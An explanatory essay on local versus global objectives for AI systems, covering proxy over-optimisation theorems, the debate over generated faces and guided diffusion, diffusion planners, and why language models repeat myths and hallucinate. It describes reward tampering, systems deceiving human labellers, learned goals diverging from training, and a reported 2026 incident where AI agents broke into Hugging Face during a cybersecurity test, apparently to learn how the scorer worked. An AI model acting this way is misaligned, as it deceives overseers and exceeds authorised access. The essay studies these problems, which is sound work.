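# Local and global objectives for AI systems: matching observed patterns or aiming at correct outcomes

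## What separates a local objective from a global one

A local objective for an AI system is a standard applied to the output itself, whether that is a paragraph, a picture or a plan. The standard is usually how well the output fits a pattern the system has learned from examples, and it takes no account of what follows from the output. A global objective is a score on how the world turns out, and the system chooses outputs for their expected effect on that score. Much of the argument about how to make capable AI systems safe concerns which kind of objective to give them. A system that chooses outputs for their effects may bring about effects that nobody wanted, while one that keeps to a pattern may be less useful and may go on keeping to it where it no longer fits.

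Suppose a town on a river asks for a flood plan. One system has learned from thousands of such plans and writes what an experienced engineer would plausibly write: a levee along the low-lying quarter, a pumping station, a siren, and a page on who closes which road. It would write the same plan even if the council were certain never to use it. Another system has a model of the river and the town, and writes whatever text it predicts will minimise flood damage. That text may well include a levee, and it may also include an upstream storage basin that no engineer in the region has thought of, which would leave the town better off. But a plan to clear the houses from the low-lying quarter would also score very well, because no houses would be left there to flood. So would a plan worded so alarmingly that the residents leave by themselves.

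Imitating engineers does not guarantee safety either. If the profession has underestimated heavy rain for thirty years, a system that imitates engineers will too.

### What "local" and "correct" can mean

Writers on this subject use "local" in three different senses. Sometimes they mean that someone judges the output without checking the outcome. For example, a reviewer might check a flood plan's arithmetic and whether it reads like competent work, but not whether the river floods.

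Sometimes "local" means that only the present step counts. Suppose the system advises the town every year, and each year's advice is scored only on that winter's damage. Researchers call such a system myopic. Its objective is still global by the definition above, because the score depends on what happens in the world. But if the system advises skipping maintenance to pay for this year's pumps, any damage this causes in later winters doesn't lower this year's score.

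"Local" can also mean close to past behaviour. Designers start from a base distribution, the probabilities that a model gives to possible outputs before any optimisation, and limit how far the finished system may move from it. A town could combine this limit with a global score by asking for the plan with the least predicted damage among those that engineers write reasonably often. A standard that applies only to the output does not by itself keep the system close to past behaviour. For example, if the town asks for the text that an automatic grader rates as the most engineer-like of all possible texts, it may get one that no engineer ever wrote.

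"Local" can also be taken literally, as a matter of distance. *Locality of goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the smallest ball around the system that contains everything needed to check the goal. The smaller the ball, the more local the goal. A simple thermostat's goal concerns only the state of its own sensor, while a goal about the whole town's safety covers miles of river. The post warns that the easy way to meet a very local goal is to tamper with the sensor, and the easy way to meet a very far-reaching one is to gather resources and control. Distance is a shaky measure of locality. One commenter pointed out that "keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being local if somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent. But the warning about tampering still holds, and it applies to pattern-matching as well. If the standard is the system's own stored idea of a good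 engineer, that idea could also be altered.

"Correct" can mean true, or it can mean having the best consequences. If a flood plan puts the worst flood in a century at 4.2 metres at the bridge, that figure is true or false regardless of what readers do with it. The two meanings can conflict. If a false figure of six metres would frighten the council into building a better levee, a system that aims only at the least damage has a reason to print six. People often describe truth as a global matter, because checking it takes evidence about the world and a learned pattern can be false (every engineer in the region may believe 3.5 metres). By the definitions used here, it is still a standard for the output, since it applies whatever the output leads to.

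A system trained against some score does not necessarily aim at that score. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's "purpose", which is what training optimises it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for, and adds that a system may not optimise for anything. Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, makes the same point with evolution, which selected for reproduction yet produced humans who use birth control. He argues that even a superhuman text predictor would be unlikely to tamper with the internet to make its predictions come true, because tampering raises the score only when done very well, so training has no gradual path towards it. He allows that a predictor could still turn out to do so.

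Knowing how a system was trained does not tell us whether its objective is local or global. In an experiment described by DeepMind (2022), researchers rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one just as competently and kept losing reward, although it could observe the losses. The designers had scored the agent on results, but it had learned a pattern, "follow the red one".

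The same care is needed when a system does maximise something. The flood planner that minimises damage relies on predicted damage, which is a number inside the system. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* describes an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. The essay argues that this agent does not care about diamonds at all, because it would be just as satisfied with a plan that fooled that person.

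### Pushing a score too far

A town can measure at least some flood damage by counting insurance claims. Its people also care about whether they can stay in the streets where they grew up, whether the river still has fish in it, and what happens to the village downstream. The insurance claims are then a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what people care about. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that what it stood for gets worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

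Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this must happen. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes. People want more of each, so true utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and leaves out the rest.

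Their first result is that if the system pushes the proxy to its maximum and the world settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some limited resources, which the system could use to improve an attribute that the proxy does include. That would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

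That need not be a disaster, because the other attributes have gone up in the meantime. For the stronger conclusion, that true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if one changes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than u.
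- At least one of the missing attributes must have a low enough floor, so that there is somewhere to fall.

Diminishing returns are the natural reason for the compactness condition to hold. If each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, then the set is compact, given some technical assumptions. The result then covers every proxy that leaves something out, whatever search method the system uses. Conversely, where compactness fails, it is possible to construct a proxy and a path along which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

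One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly, and it ends in a loss whichever pair of attributes the designers choose. The best possible mix has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's maximum has revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1, so the loss is real but far from unlimited.

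So the result depends heavily on how low the floors are. NeurIPS's *Review 1* (2020), written for the conference that published the paper, summarised the theorem as saying, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The theorem sounds less surprising in those terms. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) was favourable overall but relayed doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and about how transparent the conditions were.

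In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), true utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, so maximising happiness alone was better than doing nothing. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to separate harm from benefit.

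The compactness condition is also too strong. No utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it, yet surely a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps every value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and optimizing the proxy still drives the world into the same corner, but compactness now fails.

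In its place he offers two conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states at least one missing attribute is above its floor. If this holds, maximising the proxy never reaches those states. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state in which that attribute sits at its floor is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. In the example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) and fails from (2, 2), and both results are correct.

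Neth's account seems the better one, though Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, that the proxy leads somewhere worse than the starting point. The main difficulty is then judging whether a given situation is balanced in this way, which is far from obvious for a town whose low-lying quarter floods every spring. Like the original theorem, his argument concerns the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the damage arrives.

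A proxy can also go wrong even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where the proxy gives the real goal a large reward M but mistakenly gives some credit to an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so pursuing the goal yields a low average reward. Staying at the intermediate step yields an average of M/20, so the policy that maximises the average never leaves it. Similarly, a flood planner with a small bonus for pumping capacity might keep adding pumps and never finish the levee.

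Optimising a proxy can still raise true utility near the starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i), the utility gained per unit of cost. If the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, then within some neighbourhood of the present state every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is the best formal reason in their paper for keeping a system close to where it started. But it assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an attribute missing from the proxy without using the freed resources. Without that assumption, the system might severely reduce a missing attribute for a trifling gain, and the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

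In practice someone also has to know when to stop. Neth objects that finding the most sensitive attributes requires measuring true utility, and that people use proxies because they lack such a measurement. He suggests, more modestly, optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. People would still have to notice the decline in time and trace it to the right cause. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. Part of their case is that training never fully achieves the objective. The model cannot represent every function, it learns from finite data, and the search for the best parameters stops early, so some error remains even when the objective is perfect. They also claim that optimisation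 without a limit is liable to end in irreversible loss of control, but this depends on the more disputed premise that capable agents with almost any goal will come to resist correction.

All these results concern systems that optimize a score. Pure imitation draws outputs from the base distribution with no further selection, so the theorems do not apply to it. They begin to apply once someone asks the engineer-like system for a thousand flood plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted damage.

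In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was putting them through a cybersecurity test. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. This finding is tentative because METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

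Anyone proposing to make a system's objective more local therefore has several questions to answer. What is the pattern, and whose behaviour does it come from? What limits the optimisation: the absence of any score, a cap on how hard the system may select, a penalty for straying from the pattern, or a rule against counting later effects? How much usefulness is lost, given that the limit may rule out an idea like the upstream basin? How does the system fail, especially in situations unlike those it learned from? Can the pattern change as people learn better, or does matching it fix present values in place, which writers on AI call value lock-in?

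## The dispute over generated faces: typical examples or highest-scoring ones

In 2009 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. He thought that if a description of what people want left out one component, a powerful system following it could produce a future worth almost nothing. In one of his examples, the description covers everything about human enjoyment except that people get bored with repetition, so the system might give them a single perfect moment over and over.

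Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that we can learn little from this about the errors a trained AI would make. Setting a component to zero is a very large error, and a system that learns from many examples is more likely to make small ones. She compared values with human faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so one could call faces fragile too, yet image models trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the computer-generated portraits she saw on one website had obvious flaws, although one face was neon green goo. Children leave out noses when they draw from memory. Leaving out boredom seemed to her the same kind of mistake, made by a person trying to write down human values from memory.

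She also asked how small the error has to be. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values depending on how they reflected. An AI could therefore miss a particular person's values by some distance d and still do no worse than another human would. More training data makes d smaller. She made an exception for the bad case where training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, since d could then be almost anything.

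Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed. He replied that AIs can work out what a face is, but if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look very human. Commenters who knew image models objected that nobody generates faces that way. They were right about image models, but whether Grace's argument holds up against his reply depends on how people would use a model of human values.

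### Three ways to get a face out of a model

The website's portraits came from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator, which produces a new face from fresh noise.

Most newer image generators use diffusion instead. During training, a program takes a photograph x₀ and adds a little random noise ε to it, many times over:

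x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

The number β_t sets how much noise is added at step t. *Generative Models* (2026) gives 1,000 steps as the standard choice, with β starting at 0.0001 and ending at 0.02. If β rises evenly between those values, the final picture is almost pure noise, with the photograph at about 0.6 per cent of its original strength. A network learns to predict the noise in these noisy pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. It is sampling from a learned distribution, not searching for the best face, so if training has gone well, common kinds of face come out often and rare kinds seldom.

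DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, searches for pictures that score highly. It uses a classifier, a network that scores how strongly a picture resembles a dog or a face, and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the score. The picture soon fills with eyes and snouts in places where no animal has them. The classifier learned to tell categories apart in real pictures but didn't have to learn what real pictures look like in general, so its score can keep rising long after the picture has stopped resembling anything.

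One commenter expected the same from the discriminator in an adversarial network but had not tried it. The commenter also predicted that the faces would turn strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator. Some AI agents similarly have an "actor" that learns to choose actions that a learned "critic" rates highly. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can start to learn the critic's mistakes.

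Guided diffusion mixes sampling with maximising. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the earlier method, classifier guidance, as combining a diffusion model's own estimate with the gradient of an image classifier. The direction of each denoising step becomes

∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(y | x)

Each picture turns up very roughly in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^w, where p(x) is the base distribution over pictures, p(y | x) is the classifier's probability that picture x deserves the label y, and w sets how much the classifier counts. When w is zero, this is ordinary sampling from p(x). As w rises, the pictures become clearer examples of the label but less varied. Ho and Salimans obtained a similar trade-off without a classifier by training the model both with and without labels and combining the two estimates.

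The base distribution protects against the classifier's errors when the classifier's weight, w, is moderate, but not when w is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of ordinary portrait makes up a tenth of a model's pictures, and the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being a face. An eerie texture appears once in a billion pictures, but the classifier gives it 0.999. A program that only maximises the classifier's score picks the texture. With w = 1, the texture is still about 90 million times rarer than the portrait. The two become equally likely only when w reaches about 177.

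Guidance is difficult even for ordinary faces. Most off-the-shelf classifiers work poorly on noisy images, so some methods estimate the finished image and score that instead. *ExpertGen* (2025) notes, in discussing text-to-face generation, that these estimates still look little like real images, which makes the guidance unreliable at most steps. The methods then need complicated corrections.

### Why the most probable output can be a bad one

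A commenter suggested a more charitable reading of Soares's phrase, in which "faciest" might mean the most probable face. These generators turn random noise into faces, and the noise is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable input is all zeros. The commenter tried this input with a well-known face generator and got a normal human face.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the middle of the distribution contains something monstrous. It's a weaker answer to the general worry, partly because the most probable noise doesn't necessarily produce the most probable picture. The network stretches some regions of its input and squeezes others, which changes how densely the pictures are packed.

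The difficulty is much clearer with text. Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher who agreed with Soares on this point, observed that the most likely essay under a language model is a single word. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so shorter texts are more likely. He added that after correcting for length, the highest-scoring essay is the same word repeated over and over.

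A biased coin behaves in much the same way. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and someone flips it 100 times, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is 11 million times smaller. Yet there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they come up 8 per cent of the time. About 97 per cent of the time, the number of heads lies between 50 and 70. One random run is therefore a far better guide to how the coin behaves than the most probable run, which suggests that the coin always lands heads.

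"Write what a person would typically write" and "write the text that a person is most likely to write" are different instructions, though both are local standards. Drawing a random sample follows the first, while the second requires searching for the most probable text, which can be an essay that no person would hand in.

### Scoring plans instead of pictures

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, defended Grace's analogy and restated it in terms of two functions. Function A turns noise into realistic faces. Function B scores a predicted future state of the world much as a human would. He argued that because machine learning has learned A very well, it can probably learn B too.

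Gao replied that A and B are different kinds of function. People want B so that they can search for states of the world that score highly. B therefore has to stay accurate under a powerful search, which will find whatever states B overrates. A only has to reproduce typical faces, so it isn't subjected to such a search. He said the real counterpart of A would be a sampler that produces typical states of the world, which wouldn't help anyone tell the good ones from the bad. If you want a really good essay, being able to recognize one reliably matters more than being able to write lots of ordinary ones.

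Gao seems right about this. The success of face generators is real evidence against the idea that machine learning drops an essential part of any complicated human concept. As another commenter pointed out, that was all Grace had claimed, and it isn't obvious that safe AI requires a scorer able to withstand any search whatever. But her evidence comes from samplers. It says little about how a learned score behaves when something maximises it, and DeepDream suggests that the answer can be "badly". (Others in the discussion thought the faces beside the point. On their account a powerful AI would surely come to know what people value, and the difficulty lay in making it act on that knowledge.)

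A score can also go wrong at the scale of the world even if it judges each small part perfectly. Suppose the world consists of N regions and its total score is a sum:

U = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(x_N)

If the regions don't affect each other and each can hold any pattern, the highest total is N · u(x\*), where x\* is the best pattern for a single region. The highest-scoring world then has x\* copied into every region. Adding a preference for variety probably doesn't change much, because some mixture of patterns will then be best, and the highest-scoring world will be filled with samples from that mixture. Yudkowsky's repeated perfect moment is the same result with stretches of time in place of regions of space.

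The argument assumes that the regions are independent, but much of what people care about isn't. A good school, for example, is worth little without families living near it. The argument still shows how a pattern can become a global objective. Although each region is judged separately by how well it fits the pattern, the system chooses its actions by how much of the pattern they will produce in the world. A program that maximises the number of faces in the world therefore has a reason to acquire more space for them, unlike a program asked for a picture of a face, which is finished once it has made one.

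Another option is to do without function B and only imitate. Grace imagined something close to this elsewhere in her essay. Her example was an AI that makes strategic plans and business forecasts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but doesn't manipulate people's brains with nanotechnology, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. She thought the market might favour such systems, since employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* similarly argues that the risk of human extinction from imitators is small. It contrasts them with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, and suggests that regulators could safely treat the two differently.

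Soares answered that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. This may dismiss these systems too quickly, given how much of the economy depends on competent imitation. A more practical worry is that a sampler can become part of a maximiser. As with the thousand flood plans, a user can generate many pictures with an image model and keep only the highest-scoring one, and a planning AI could do the same by itself.

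### Trading quality for typicality

Cannell did not propose to maximise B alone. He argued that a discriminator learns only where the boundaries between categories lie, so it doesn't contain enough information to produce a good essay or picture. Getting a good essay, in his view, requires sampling from the distribution of good essays, and guided diffusion is one way to do that. He suggested that planning could work the same way, with a model of possible futures replacing the image model and the utility function, which scores how good a future is, replacing the classifier.

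Gao agreed that this would keep the results realistic, and compared it to the penalty that developers use to stop a language model from drifting too far from ordinary text. He objected, however, that it works because "you trade off quality for typicality". Little quality is lost with faces, since they are common in the training pictures anyway, but he expected most good futures to look very strange from the present. He also pointed out that a system with an imperfect model of the world would in effect have to stick to plans that are not too different from what people have done before.

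The formula for guidance supports him in the extreme case. If the base distribution gives a plan a probability of zero, then p(x) · p(y | x)^w is also zero, however good the plan and however large the weight. Giving the scorer more weight will not lead a flood planner to propose an upstream storage basin if its training data contained nothing like one. In practice, learned models rarely give exact zeros, and they can combine familiar parts in new ways, so how much is lost will depend on how unusual the best plans are.

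Cannell replied that the planner could be retrained on futures it had simulated itself, and would then learn to do new things. He added that humans don't seem to have much difficulty planning for weird futures. Retraining may well restore some of the lost usefulness, but it also weakens the protection. The base distribution was reassuring because it came from things that had actually happened, and each round of retraining makes it depend more on the planner's guesses.

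They disagreed even more about whether hard optimisation does harm at all. Cannell thought more optimisation would give worse outcomes only in fairly contrived scenarios. In his view, trouble arises when the generating model grows and the scoring model doesn't, and developers can avoid this by scaling both together. Gao asked him to imagine replacing the learned scorer with a large group of perfect human labellers. He said even they could be fooled by a good-looking front with nothing behind it. If the task is very hard, deceiving the labellers may be easier than doing it, and a system rewarded for their approval will tend to deceive them. The labellers would also have trouble judging whether a plan would have the intended result.

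Cannell answered that testing in a closed simulation should prevent deception, and that he saw no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones. The second point holds for a planner that picks a plan at random, but not for one that compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, because it will tend to keep plans whose scores are overestimates.

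Gao made a testable prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those containing faces. He predicted that if a classifier were then used to guide the model towards faces, it would be "really fiddly or impossible" to get good faces that aren't weird and nightmarish. If he is right, guidance can only select from what a model already produces.

Nobody seems to have published that experiment. A related one appears in *Towards High-Fidelity Text-Guided 3D Face Generation and Manipulation Using only Images* (2023), which used only photographs of faces as training data. The researchers wanted their generator to respond to descriptions such as "He is a werewolf wearing glasses". They made a frozen copy of the generator and had both versions produce a face. They then used CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common space, to measure the direction from the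 frozen copy's face to the new one. They trained the generator until that direction was parallel to the direction from the word "Photo" to the target description. They report that this produced 3D faces in different styles.

So a scorer can push a generator beyond its training photographs. But this result is a poor test of Gao's prediction, because a werewolf's face is still a face and the generator was trained only on faces. The method also changed the generator's parameters, while Gao's set-up keeps the base model fixed. *Generative Models* mentions a different obstacle, which is that classifier guidance suits novel categories poorly because a classifier has a finite list of labels. In Gao's test, the classifier could recognize faces, and the limitation would be in the image model.

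### What diffusion planners can do

In 2022, Cannell wasn't sure whether anyone had tried planning by diffusion. Researchers had begun to, and by February 2025 Huh and Mohapatra had tested several versions on a range of simulated control tasks in *Maximize Your Diffusion*. Their planners treat a sequence of future states and actions roughly as an image model treats a picture. They start from noise and remove it until a coherent sequence of movements remains.

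They first trained each planner on recorded behaviour. Then they fine-tuned it to

maximise E[r(z)] subject to div(π, X) ≤ δ

where r(z) is the reward for plan z, π is the planner's distribution over plans, X is the distribution it learned from the recordings, and δ is the furthest that the one may move from the other. The reward signal came from a separate network that had learned to estimate how well an action would turn out. This is very close to what Cannell had in mind, a learned scorer that pushes on a learned sampler within limits.

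The return the planners actually achieved rose by 43 per cent on average. The results below are for the basic version of one planner, on benchmarks that researchers usually scale so that 100 means expert performance.

| Simulated task | Recorded behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | Mix of medium and expert | 52.5 | 107.2 |
| One-legged hopping robot | Random movements | 0.5 | 4.2 |
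| Running robot | Mix of medium and expert | 85.2 | 97.8 |
| Running robot | Random movements | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | "Play" recordings | 0.0 | 57.3 |

Both men could find support in these results. Optimizing against a learned scorer improved real performance, as Cannell expected. But where the recordings contained only random movements, the hopping robot remained close to useless, which fits Gao's view that a planner tied to its base distribution can't go far beyond it. The maze was an exception, as the planner went from never succeeding to succeeding fairly often, probably because the recordings contained pieces of useful routes that it could learn to join together.

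Fine-tuning also made the planners less varied, with the average spread of their returns falling from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. When Huh and Mohapatra added a term to preserve variety on one group of benchmarks, the average improvement there dropped from 32.2 to 20.3 per cent.

Some training runs also collapsed, especially under reinforcement learning, and the researchers left those out of their results. In a simple navigation task, they scored plans on whether each step would really follow from the one before. The score stayed fairly stable as they adjusted the limits on divergence, but it fell sharply when they passed plans several times through an extra model that rewrites them for higher reward. Letting the planner gather new experience in the simulated environment made training steadier, and no runs collapsed. This supports Cannell's hope for retraining, although the new data here came from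 the environment rather than from the planner's own output.

The rewards in these tasks are simple measures, such as how far a robot runs or whether it reaches the end of a maze. A simulated robot that falls over gets a low return whatever its scorer predicted, so these experiments don't show what happens when the judges themselves can be fooled.

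## Language models that continue text: likely words against true ones

Language models are the largest working example of a system that matches patterns. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. To turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, developers post-train it to answer questions and decline harmful requests.

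### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining reduces a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution that the training texts come from, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

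The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p, that is, when the model gives every text the probability it has in the training distribution. The loss doesn't depend on whether a text is true or what happens once someone reads it, so it is a local objective.

Suppose 70 per cent of texts about knuckle cracking claim that it causes arthritis, and 30 per cent correctly deny it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 3.23, so training pushes it back towards the myth. A model that matches these frequencies exactly repeats the myth 70 per cent of the time if users sample from it, and every time if they always take the most probable answer. Its answers also reflect the beliefs of the period its texts come from, and those texts may become less varied as models write more of the web.

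A correct statement is more likely to follow the opening lines of a medical textbook than a post on a gossip forum, and a good predictor has to track that difference. A base model may therefore contain the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. But pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to separate what is true from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by giving models a prompt with examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then testing them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true, instead of steadily improving.

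Some theorists define facts and hallucinations without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) uses a framework from Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the document distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. By this definition, the model hallucinates when it produces a true statement missing from Wikipedia, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

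### Measuring imitated falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) set out to measure how often language models repeat human mistakes. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The term excludes mistakes a model makes because it hasn't learned the pattern well enough, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct product is 152,643.

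"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" presents 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore score 100 per cent by always answering "No comment", so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

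The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions. A person who answered 250 of them with internet access was truthful on 94 per cent. Of the model's answers, 21 per cent were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's. Another 42 per cent of the model's answers were false but informative, the kind most likely to mislead someone.

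Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. This pattern is expected if false answers come from the training text, because larger models fit that text better.

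Lin and colleagues picked many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 failed them, which lowered its score. But a different family of models, which they hadn't used to select questions, showed the same trend with size. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These results make it likely that imitation caused much of the trend.

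The trend with size has not lasted. By early 2025 the most capable models were often the most truthful on this test, and scores tended to rise with size even among base models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since surpassed by newer models, was probably close to human performance on a simplified version. Base models still did substantially worse than chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

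The multiple-choice version of the test was also flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Models scored much the same on both versions, so they had probably not been exploiting this flaw.

### Why true texts still produce false answers

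Models also invent claims that nobody has written. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every training text were true.

Their proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with the training texts all coming from V. It compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half the texts to be judged come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task if one counts it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

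err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of texts it misjudges, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is at that threshold.

The model can misclassify a text in two ways. Accepting an error means giving it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. Rejecting a valid text means giving it a low probability. But a calibrated model gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. When there are far more errors than valid texts, most of that probability must fall on errors.

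Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. Tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Birthdays are a clear case because they follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, and for each person there are 364 wrong ones. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

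err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share that appear once, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, an sr of 20 per cent gives a lower limit of about 19 per cent.

In such cases a model has learned that people state birthdays confidently, but not the birthdays themselves. More data should therefore make a model invent fewer birthdays, though it would not stop the model from repeating a popular myth. A model could avoid both kinds of error by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text very poorly. So Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, and they need another explanation for why it persists after post-training.

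They put this down to how developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Guessing is always at least as good. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

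p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure loses a point on average by answering.

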